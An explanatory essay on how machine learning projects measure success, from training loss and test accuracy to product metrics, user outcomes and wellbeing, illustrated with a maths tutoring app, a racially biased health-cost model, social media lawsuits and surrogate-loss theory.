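# Loss, accuracy and user wellbeing as measures of success in machine learning projects

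## From training a model to helping a user: what gets measured

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The finished program, called a model, takes an input such as a photograph, a patient's record or a typed question and returns a prediction or a reply. Companies put models into products to help the people who use them, and they judge the work by how often the model was right, how many people came back to the product and how much money came in. These numbers are indirect measures of the benefit to users, which takes longer to determine.

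Success can be measured at six stages, from training a model to improving a user's life: training loss, test accuracy, a product metric, a company result, a user outcome and wellbeing. A team can read the loss within seconds, at almost no cost. Changes in wellbeing take months or years to observe and are hard to attribute to any one product. Most teams therefore rely on the early measures and assume that the later ones will improve too.

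### A maths app for 12-year-olds

Suppose a company sells schools a yearly subscription to a maths practice app. Pupils aged 12 use it in class and at home to work through short sets of questions. The app contains two models. Every week, the first uses each pupil's practice record to estimate the chance that the pupil will fall behind, meaning a score below the expected level on the school's end-of-year test. If the chance is high, the app flags the pupil on a list for the teacher. The second model is a chat tutor that pupils can ask for help when they are stuck on a question. The company wants the tutor to coach pupils without giving them the answers.

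Both models have real counterparts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses as an example the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran from 2012 to 2023. The system gave educators a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 facts about each one. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons and exercises, runs a chat tutor named Khanmigo. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), Khan Academy's Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues describe how they measure the tutor.

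### Training, loss and the test set

Training fits a model to examples. For the flagging model, an example is one pupil from an earlier school year: the practice record, plus a label that states whether the pupil fell behind. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and compares each prediction with its label. The result is the loss, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as a measure of how far a prediction is from its label. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to make the loss smaller, and moves on to the next batch. A prediction of 90% for a pupil who did fall behind adds little to the loss. The same prediction for a pupil who did well adds a lot. (The usual formula for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy.)

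The language model behind the chat tutor is first trained to predict the next word of stored text, so the label is the word that came next. Developers then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies, such as ratings and side-by-side comparisons. Neither stage measures whether a child learned any maths. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that relying on such judgements assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a good guide to what benefits them over time.

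Even the flagging model's label, a test score, is a substitute. The company cares about pupils who are starting to struggle with maths, but it uses the score because it already has it. Google's glossary calls such data proxy labels and gives the example of using workplace accidents as a label for employees' stress, though accidents may rise and fall for other reasons.

A model can reach a low training loss by matching the quirks of its examples so closely that it fails on new ones, which is called overfitting. To guard against this, developers hold back part of the data, the test set, and check the model on it after training. About 60–80% of the data usually goes to training, according to LibreTexts' *What Is Machine Learning*. With records of 10,000 past pupils, the maths company might train on 7,000 and hold back 3,000.

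Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer is right. The flagging model outputs a probability, so someone has to choose a cut-off, say 50%, above which the app flags the pupil. If the decision to flag or not matches the actual outcome for 2,400 of the 3,000 pupils in the test set, the test accuracy is 80%.

### Testing with stored examples and with live users

Checking the flagging model on held-back records is a form of offline evaluation, which means testing a model on stored examples without live users. O'Reilly's *Evaluating Machine Learning Models* contrasts this with online evaluation, which measures the deployed model on live data.

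There is no single right answer to compare a chat tutor's reply with, so developers have to decide which behaviour to count. Khan Academy has stored 63 conversations in which its tutor, Khanmigo, gave away the final answer to an exercise. A language-model judge found them, and a human expert confirmed each one. Developers run a new version of the tutor on all 63 and count how often it gives the answer away again. The test covers only one reply at a time, though, and a real pupil would respond differently to a different reply, which would change the rest of the conversation. For that reason, Udeshi and colleagues rely mainly on live experiments to judge quality.

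The standard live experiment is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Suppose half the pupils keep the current tutor and half get a version that asks a question before it offers a hint. Random assignment spreads keen and reluctant pupils, and strong and weak ones, across both groups, so the tutor is the only consistent difference between them. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) explains that this lets a company attribute a difference in results to the change. With few pupils, luck alone can still produce a gap, so companies prefer large tests.

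Khan Academy usually assigns conversations, rather than pupils, to versions at random, because this yields more independent data points. One pupil may therefore use version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday. Such a test can show which version more often leads to a right answer on the next question, but not which one raises end-of-term marks, because the same pupil's marks would reflect both versions.

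### The six measures in the app

| Measure | In the maths app | Who usually watches it | How soon they can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Error in the predicted chance of falling behind; for the tutor, error in predicting the next word | Engineers who train the models | Seconds |
| Test accuracy | Share of held-back pupils the model classifies correctly; for the tutor, share of stored conversations in which it keeps the answer back | Engineers and data scientists | Minutes to hours after training |
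| Product metric | Practice days per pupil per week; share of next questions right without help | Product managers | Days to weeks |
| Company result | Pupils still active after six months; schools that renew | Executives and investors | A quarter to a year |
| User outcome | Maths skill on an independent test | Teachers, schools and outside researchers | Two months to two years |
| Wellbeing | The pupil's mood, confidence, friendships and control over free time | Pupils and parents; seldom anyone at the company | Months to years |

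Test accuracy can be measured quickly only because the labels come from pupils who have already finished the school year. For this year's pupils, nobody can check the flags until the end-of-year test.

Teams choose how soon to measure a product's effects. Khan Academy picked live measures for Khanmigo partly because they change within one or two weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that a typical experiment across the industry lasts between three days and three months. The platforms monitor their long-term business results quarterly or yearly, too slowly for an ordinary test to capture, so they extrapolate from the short test.

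A user outcome can be available sooner than a company result. A school can give a maths test after eight weeks, well before its subscription comes up for renewal. User outcomes still sit further from model training because they are harder to measure. The app logs practice days automatically, but a test requires someone to write fair questions, find comparable classes that don't use the app and persuade teachers to take part.

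### What has to hold between one measure and the next

Training loss is a usable proxy for test accuracy as long as the model has learned patterns that also hold for pupils it has not seen. Test accuracy predicts accuracy in use fairly well if next year's pupils resemble those in the stored records. A new curriculum, or a sale to schools in another country, can make pupils differ from those records without changing the training loss or test accuracy. Google's glossary states that the goal is to make good predictions on real-world examples, not to reach the lowest possible training loss.

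An accurate flag changes what pupils do only if a teacher sees it in time, learns something new from it and has some help to offer. Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the risk scores, and nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response. Without such data, it is unclear whether even very accurate scores helped anyone. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), which also discusses Wisconsin, considers how much better a model is at finding pupils at risk than the methods already in place, which test accuracy does not measure. If the maths teacher could have named the same pupils from memory, the flags change little. A model can also be accurate without finding any pupils at risk. If one pupil in five falls behind, a model that flags nobody is 80% accurate.

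An accurate model can also fail because its predictions come too late. Google's *Measuring success*, a guide for project teams, describes a hypothetical model that predicts with 95% quality which customers are about to leave a service. Revenue does not rise, possibly because the model predicts departures only seven days ahead, too late to offer customers a reason to stay. The guide advises teams to find out early whether better predictions improve the business metric, typically by releasing the model to 1% of users and observing the results. It counts both click-through rate and revenue as "business metrics". For the maths app, product metrics and company results are worth separating, because a week of heavy practice and a contract renewal can have different causes.

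Many product metrics measure engagement, the recorded use of a product, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010) describes engagement as a user's level of involvement, which teams at Google measured by the frequency, intensity or depth of use. The Gmail team tracked the share of active users who visited on five or more days in the past week. This measure strongly predicted retention, the share of users still using the product at a later date, so the team could treat it as an early sign of how many users would stay.

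A product metric can stand in for a later company result only if it changes when that result changes, and for the same reason. Cruder counts often fail this condition. Rodden and colleagues note that page views rise when a feature is popular, but also when a confusing page sends people clicking around for a way out. A count of weekly users could grow even if every one of last week's users had left, as long as enough new ones arrived.

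Khan Academy uses "engagement" in two senses. Behavioural engagement is the number of turns in a conversation with the tutor. Cognitive engagement is whether the pupil explains, infers and argues back instead of asking for the answer. Only behavioural engagement matches what product teams ordinarily mean by the word, and a pupil can score well on it by repeatedly asking the tutor for answers.

The step from company result to user outcome is the weakest in the chain, because it infers a cause from its effect. At best, a school renews its subscription because it saw its pupils learn. Renewals therefore indicate learning only if the school can see the learning and gives it more weight than price, convenience and how much the pupils like the app. The school also pays for the tutor while the pupils use it, so a contract can last for years because it satisfies people who never open the tutor. Retention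 has a similar weakness. Denton and colleagues observe that platforms commonly treat it as a proxy for users' long-term satisfaction, although people can keep using a product for other reasons, including addiction.

A product metric can also be tied directly to the user outcome, rather than through the company's finances. Khan Academy reasons that a good tutor gets pupils to think harder in conversation, which builds skill and so improves their standardised test results. Its main live measure for exercises is whether a pupil who has used Khanmigo gets the next question in the same exercise right without help. This is still a proxy, since a pupil may solve one more fraction problem today and none months later, but it measures what the pupil can do rather than how long they use the product.

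A user outcome is a change in a user's life caused by the product, such as something learned or an illness treated. Global Affairs Canada's *Results-Based Management Tip Sheet 2.1*, written for aid projects, separates such changes from outputs, which are the goods and services a project delivers. An explanation from the chat tutor is an output. The tip sheet places changes in knowledge or skill above outputs, then changes in behaviour or performance, and finally changes in a person's condition or wellbeing. Each level depends on the one below it, and no single organisation fully controls any of the outcomes. In the maths app, learning to add fractions unaided would come before doing better in class, and both are user outcomes.

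Measuring skill properly requires a separate trial. In *Teaching with Gemini*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI (2026) enrolled 1,763 secondary pupils in Sierra Leone and randomly assigned their classrooms to lessons with or without Google's chat tutor. Teachers in the tutor classrooms were to use it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used the tutor. The researchers recorded hours of use separately from maths learning so that they would not confuse the two. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) spent two years on a comparable trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools.

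Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, including mood, satisfaction, relationships and control over one's own time. Theories differ on what it includes. Denton and colleagues divide it into four parts: thinking and learning, social relationships, emotional life, and a sense of identity and agency. Better maths can be used as a measure of wellbeing only if the other parts do not get worse as a result. A 12-year-old might master fractions but spend every evening on the app, or pass the test but stop believing she can work anything out without the tutor.

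Finding that out means following people over time, with repeated diaries or with panels of participants who answer the same questions repeatedly. These methods are hard to run at scale, and family, friends and school affect the answers as much as any app does. The findings also tend to arrive after developers have finished the model. Even in the short Sierra Leone trial, Google updated the tutor partway through, so pupils spent the last three weeks with a different version.

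## Stating the goal, and how wellbeing drops out of it

A project goal describes what should change for someone once a product is in use. A metric is a number the team expects to move when that change happens. A team that picks the metric first can end up with a goal that only restates it. For example, the goal "Raise practice by one day per pupil per week" leaves out what the extra practice is for, so the maths company could reach it without noticing that the pupils had learned nothing.

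### Writing the goal first

A useful goal statement covers who the product will affect, what should change for them, what harm the team can foresee, and what evidence would show that the project had failed.

The people affected usually outnumber the users. For the maths app, they include the teacher who receives the flags, the parents, and the pupils the model does not flag, who may get less of the teacher's time. The school is the paying customer and needs a separate entry.

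*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses a case in which the goal leaves someone out. Some US universities predict how much each applicant is willing to pay and set financial aid accordingly. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover one poor student's tuition, and split it among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. They pay the rest of their fees, and over four years the university takes in an extra $240,000. Even if the predictions are excellent, the goal doesn't include the poor student, so no measure of the model's success counts her loss. With a different goal, such as the most diverse intake that reaches a set graduation rate after five years, the same kind of analysis would favour different applicants.

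The change a team wants should be one that someone outside the company could check. "Better learning outcomes" is too vague. "Pupils who can't yet add fractions will be able to do so without help by June" specifies the people, the skill and the date. Finishing 20 exercises in the app would not qualify, because that is only use of the product.

Some foreseeable harms come from errors. A wrong flag may put a capable pupil in a remedial group and lead her to believe she is bad at maths. Other harms come from a product that works as intended. A patient tutor available at nine in the evening can take up a pupil's free time, and a pupil who can always get a hint may stop trying on her own. Before launch these are guesses, but the team can use them to decide what to watch.

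The team should decide what would count as failure before it has any results, because afterwards it is easy to interpret almost any number favourably. The maths company might decide in September that the flags have failed if flagged pupils score no better in June than similar pupils at schools without the app.

It makes sense to choose what the model will predict only after stating the goal. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes this choice as translating the goal into numerical data, as when a lender represents creditworthiness by the chance of a missed payment. The paper recommends that developers borrow validity tests from social science. One test is whether the proposed target predicts other outcomes it should be related to. The maths company could check whether past pupils with low end-of-year scores struggled the following year. If they did not, the score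 is a poor target, however accurately a model predicts it.

### What teams write down

Ordinary advice on goals covers much less. Google's guide for project teams asks them to define business metrics and model metrics before they start, and it ranks business metrics first: "They're the reason you're using ML: you want to improve the business." There is no category for effects on users. The guide lists five sample goals:

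- cut a data centre's monthly electricity costs by 30%
- increase revenue from product recommendations by 12%
- increase the click-through rate by 9%
- increase customer sentiment in opt-in surveys by 20%
- increase time on page by 4%.

The survey goal comes closest to the user's point of view, but it covers only people who choose to answer, and liking a product is a small part of how someone's life is going. The goal for time on page has no condition attached, even though time on page, like page views, can rise because readers are lost.

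An exercise in the guide asks how to judge a language model used as a customer support agent. The correct answer is that the share of resolved cases requiring a human falls from 72% to 50%. Very favourable feedback from early users is not enough, because it is usually qualitative and the team needs a number. Preferring numbers makes sense, since a team can never be shown to have missed a vague goal. But if the company counts abandoned chats as resolved, customers who give up on reaching a person will help it meet the target.

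Google also tells teams to set "acceptability goals", limits that a model must meet before it is fit for use, such as incorrect output below 0.1%. A team could set the same kind of limit on harm to users, but Google's examples all concern the model's errors.

Research papers have a similar emphasis. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It went through the main non-technical parts of each paper sentence by sentence and recorded every quality presented as desirable. Performance, which usually meant higher accuracy on some dataset, appeared in 96% of the papers. Generalisation to new data appeared in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%.

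The researchers also searched specifically for ethical principles and user rights. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Of the papers, 68% didn't mention any need in society that the work might serve, and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would serve one. 98% didn't mention possible harm.

These figures describe influential research up to 2019, not typical product work, and a paper about the theory of training methods may have no users to discuss. The figures are relevant to products partly because engineers pick up vocabulary from research. Birhane and colleagues found that the papers used "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for performance and accuracy. An engineer who learns the field from such papers learns to call a model better when it is more accurate.

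### How "a good lead" became a credit score above 500

A goal can also change after a team has agreed on it. Passi and Barocas, who gave the scholarship example, describe a project at a large US internet company where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. The project was for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to car dealers.

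CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues thought quality depended on a person's salary, and others thought it depended on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and so had to be someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules for approving finance, so the data scientists planned to predict which dealer would accept which person.

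This required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The data scientists asked the business team to invest in collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had, and found credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476–525, that differed between suppliers. Then the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval. A good lead now meant a person with a credit score above 500, and the model had to predict which leads met that definition.

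The models did little better than a coin flip for people in the range around 500, and many people fell in that range. The team considered buying more data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell whether the data would help without paying for it first. The project stopped two months later.

Each substitution was sensible in itself, and people kept calling the aim "lead quality" throughout the project. But the two targets differed greatly for the people who wanted a car. A model that matches people with dealers gives almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer. With a cut-off at 500, people below it might never reach one, even if dealers had financed similar people before. However, matching would have repeated the dealers' existing biases, while the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to pass over, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was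 fairer. The team did not explicitly debate either effect. The data available, their cost and the difficulty of the prediction shaped the target far more than anyone's ethical views.

None of the definitions that the researchers report measured whether a loan would leave the borrower better off. CarCorp's customers were the dealers, to whom it sold borrowers as leads. Standard process guides tell teams to translate the business aim into a prediction target at the start of a project, but CarCorp's team kept doing this until the end. A team therefore has to reread its goal statement each time it changes the target.

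### Why wellbeing goes missing

Wellbeing can drop out of a project in the same gradual way, without anyone deciding against it.

Wellbeing drops out of the goal partly because it is slow to measure. According to Birhane and colleagues, one common argument for treating machine learning as neutral is that its long-term effects are too difficult to predict. The difficulty is real, but it doesn't justify leaving wellbeing out of the goal, because a company can use a faster measure to guide its work during the year and still commit to checking wellbeing at the end.

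The company's logs also contain no record of wellbeing. The app stores every answer a pupil types, but not whether she went to bed upset. If a team doesn't yet track the metric it wants to improve, Google advises building a way to track it first. For wellbeing, that might be a short questionnaire each term. It is easier to drop the aim and use the data already in the logs, as CarCorp did when it turned to credit scores.

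Often no team is responsible for users' wellbeing either. Suppose the engineers at the maths company are responsible for accuracy, the product managers for practice and the sales staff for renewals. A new version of the tutor keeps pupils working later in the evening. The product managers see more practice, while parents complain to support staff who have no say over the tutor. Researchers can also pass on responsibility. Birhane and colleagues describe the common claims that effects on society lie outside researchers' expertise and that critics should blame whoever deploys a system with bad data. If the people who deploy the system consider the model the engineers' responsibility, nobody takes responsibility for its effects.

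Bonuses and promotions can then turn an oversight into a preference. A manager whose bonus depends on practice days has a personal reason to launch the version that keeps pupils up late. She may do so without being callous, because she sees practice figures every week and never sees any about sleep. Publication has a similar role in research, where institutions use acceptance at leading conferences to judge researchers, and some reviewers expect a paper to beat every earlier system. The case against such bonuses for product teams rests on general reasoning about incentives, since neither Birhane and colleagues nor Passi and Barocas compared teams with different pay rules.

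The causes reinforce one another. A company can't tie bonuses to something it doesn't measure, and managers have little reason to pay for a measurement that doesn't affect anyone's bonus.

### When health costs stood in for health

A thoroughly documented case of a convenient target comes from US health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use prediction models to decide whom to offer them to. By industry estimates, models of this type score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the model's inputs and scores, along with later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

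The stated goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The developers chose each patient's total medical cost over the year as the label.

The model worked when measured against that label. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, at $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score. A team that checked only its own target would have found little sign of bias. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, the score above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

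The developers had left race out of the inputs, but the gap came from using cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Possible reasons include discrimination by doctors, lower trust in the health system, poor transport, and jobs and childcare that leave no time for appointments. A sick person who doesn't get care costs little, so a model that predicts costs correctly will rank her too low.

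To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models the same way, each on a different label, and tested them on patients whose records they had left out of training. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
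|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

As expected, the model trained on illness captured more illness and less cost. The differences in those two columns are modest, so any of the labels could have seemed reasonable, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled.

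A larger rise in the same work, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The simulated rise indicates the size of the gap, but no retrained model achieved that rise.

Human review did little to close the gap. Doctors considered patients from the 55th percentile upwards for the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illness within the same score bands would have made it 26.9%.

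After the researchers contacted the model's manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

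The manufacturer had reasons for originally choosing cost as its target. The programme existed partly to save money, insurers already recorded costs in detail, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare the ten most widely used models. Neither health nor wellbeing has a single precise measure, but the hospital also had diagnoses and laboratory results on file, so the researchers could use them to build a better label. With such records, even a small sample may be enough to compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the health-cost problem with a method called AEquity, and used data on 1,024 patients to identify which of the three labels produced the least bias. The maths company has no records of its pupils' confidence or sleep, so it would first have to collect that information.

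### Social media companies in court

In 2026, a jury in Los Angeles considered whether Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent towards young users in how they designed their products. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. US law protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos.

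In March the jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a $375 million penalty.

Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The same complexity makes wellbeing hard to use as a project goal, and we can't tell from one person's history what she would have been like without Instagram. The jury decided whether negligence had been a substantial factor in one woman's case, and didn't have to settle what social media does to teenagers in general.

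In June, the trial judge denied both companies' requests for a new trial. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta also said it would appeal in New Mexico.

A larger case led Meta to agree to change its products. US states had accused the company of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding this from the public. In August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states for $17 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion. Under the proposed terms, Meta would set a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features that invite social comparison, such as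 "like" counts. One of the sample goals in Google's project guide is more time on page, whereas the settlement would limit how long children can spend on Meta's platforms.

A second trial in Los Angeles ended before it had a jury. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* (2026) reported that two plaintiffs had accused Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, of keeping them hooked with features such as endless scrolling. Meta settled during jury selection at the end of October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* (2026) reported Snap's settlements on 2 November. The appeals against the March verdict now matter more, because settlements don't resolve the dispute about causes.

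### Two goals for the maths app

The maths company can decide for itself how much of the pupil to include in its goal. With invented figures, a conventional statement might read:

> By the end of the school year, pupils will practise on four days a week, up from three. The model will identify pupils at risk of falling behind with 85% accuracy. At least 90% of schools will renew their subscriptions.

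The company can check each of these figures against its logs, its contracts and the schools' test results. It could also reach all three while pupils learned nothing from the app and slept less. A statement that includes the pupil's wellbeing is longer, and it requires comparison schools, a questionnaire and a person whose job is to report the results:

> The app is for 12-year-olds who are struggling with maths, including those whose teachers haven't noticed. By June, more of them will be able to solve fraction problems without help than similar pupils at schools without the app. They will be as confident and well rested as those pupils, and have as much free time. We foresee three harms: a child who is flagged may decide she is bad at maths, pupils may come to rely on the tutor for every step, and practice may take up their evenings. The project will have failed if our pupils do no better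 than the comparison pupils on a test the schools set, or if they score more than 5 points out of 100 lower on a termly questionnaire about confidence, sleep and free time. The head of pupil welfare, whose pay does not depend on practice days or renewals, will report both results to the board in July.

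## What training loss says about accuracy

The maths company wants its flagging model to be right about as many pupils as possible, but the training program directly reduces only the loss. The company relies on accuracy rising as a result. It usually does, but one measure can also improve while the other gets worse.

### Why models train on a loss

In gradient descent, the program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This method rarely works directly on accuracy, because a slight change to the parameters almost never changes it.

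Suppose a pupil in the training data fell behind, and the model gives her a 30% chance of doing so. With a cut-off at 50%, the model is wrong about her. Raising the figure to 31% is an improvement, but she still counts as one error until it passes 50%. Accuracy is flat nearly everywhere and jumps at a few points, so the program can't use its slope to decide how to adjust the model.

Searching for the fewest errors is rarely practical without a slope to follow. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) notes that this search is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. Developers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the number of errors.

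The usual surrogate for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of *p*, the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

loss = −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of the pupil's actual outcome, whether she fell behind or did well. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.11 at 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and 4.61 at 0.01, with no upper limit. Raising *p* for the pupil from 30% to 31% lowers her loss from 1.20 to 1.17, so the program can detect the improvement.

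The model computes a score for each pupil, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability. When the score moves slightly towards the right answer, the loss falls by 1 − *p* times the size of the move, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This rate is 0.7 for the pupil at 30% and only 0.05 for one at 95%, whom the model already classifies correctly. The worst predictions therefore have the most influence on training. The rate never reaches zero, so training also continues to raise the model's confidence in answers that are already right.

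### Two models, four pupils

With two possible outcomes and a cut-off at 50%, a model can be wrong only when it gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 or less. Every error therefore adds at least −ln(0.5), or 0.693, to the total loss, and no example adds less than zero. It follows that:

error rate ≤ mean loss ÷ 0.693

If the mean loss on the 3,000 test pupils is 0.30, the model can be wrong about at most 43% of them. This limit is loose, and it is useless once the mean loss passes 0.693. It also gives only a maximum, because a model can have a high loss without making any errors.

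The following table compares two models on the same four pupils. It lists the probability that each model gave to what actually happened.

| | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 | Pupil 4 | Mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 75% |

Model B has less than half the loss of model A, but it is less accurate. Its loss is about 0.01 on each of the first three pupils and 0.92 on the fourth, while model A's is 0.51 on all four. Both models are within the limit on errors. At its loss, model A could make at most two errors and makes none, while model B could make at most one and makes one.

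If the app only puts names on a list, model A is better for these pupils. If the teacher uses the probabilities to decide whom to see first, model B is more informative about three of them. Neither number reflects the possibility that missing a struggling pupil may be worse than flagging one needlessly.

Model A's loss comes entirely from low confidence. If the company multiplied its scores by ten, each 0.60 would become 0.98 and the mean loss would fall from 0.51 to 0.02, without changing any answers. The same change to model B would turn its 0.40 into 0.02 and raise its mean loss from 0.24 to 1.02, again without changing its accuracy. More generally, *Exploring the Role of Loss Functions in Multiclass Classification* (Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak) points out that once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs can push the training loss to zero. Loss can therefore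 fall because a model gets more answers right or only because it becomes more confident in the same answers.

### What the theory guarantees

A model with a lower loss can make more errors, but Bartlett and colleagues proved conditions under which a surrogate is still a sound target. Excess error is the gap between a model's error rate and the lowest rate that any rule could achieve. That lowest rate is usually above zero, since two pupils with identical records can end the year differently. Excess loss is the corresponding gap for the surrogate. For a suitable surrogate, the excess loss limits how large the excess error can be, and as the excess loss shrinks to zero, so does the excess error, whatever the population.

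A suitable surrogate is called "classification-calibrated". Suppose 70% of pupils with a certain record fall behind. Some prediction on the correct side of 50%, in this case above it, must then give a lower average loss than every prediction on the wrong side. The same must hold for every other percentage except exactly 50.

A simple test shows whether minimising a convex loss, one whose curve never bends downwards, leads a model to the likelier outcome. At the point where the model is undecided, the curve must have a single slope, and it must run downhill towards the right answer. Cross-entropy passes this test. Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a convex, steadily falling curve that fails because it has a kink at that point. If an outcome has a 40% chance, the model minimises this loss by staying exactly undecided instead of favouring the likelier outcome.

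The limit on excess error depends on the surrogate loss. For cross-entropy, their formula implies that the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. A model with a loss within 0.02 of the lowest possible could still have an error rate 20 percentage points above the lowest possible. To guarantee a gap of no more than 2 points, the loss would have to be within 0.0002 of its minimum. The limit is lower when few cases are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

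The theorem assumes that there are two classes, that averages are taken over the whole population instead of a sample, and that the model can be practically any function. Bartlett and colleagues make these assumptions to isolate the effect of replacing the error count with a surrogate. The maths company has 7,000 training records and one type of model, so the lowest loss it can reach may be well above the lowest possible. If so, the model with lower loss can also have lower accuracy without contradicting the theorem, as happens with models A and B.

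The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will get close to the minimum. Demirkaya and colleagues compared cross-entropy with squared loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In theory, either should lead a flexible enough model to the best possible classifier. They trained the same network with each loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With 25 of the classes, both losses led to perfect accuracy on the training images. With all 100, test accuracy stalled below 20% with squared loss, even after an extensive search for better settings. A version of squared loss that gave extra weight to the correct class reached about 65%.

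### When test loss rises and accuracy improves

Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. It therefore depends on both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted thing happens. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, of which 80 should be right. The term "classification-calibrated" describes a loss function, and a model trained on such a loss can still be badly calibrated.

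A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The team groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the flagging model makes 800 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right. It makes another 200 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 60% right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 8 points. Overall accuracy is 80%, but it doesn't measure the overconfidence in the larger group.

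When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the test loss rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. It becomes more confident on test images too, including those it gets wrong. If the probability it assigns to the right answer on such an image drops from 10% to 1%, the loss on that image rises by 2.3. A few thousand errors of this kind can outweigh the gain from classifying a few more images correctly. A team that stopped training at the lowest test loss would have kept a less accurate network than the one it could have had by continuing.

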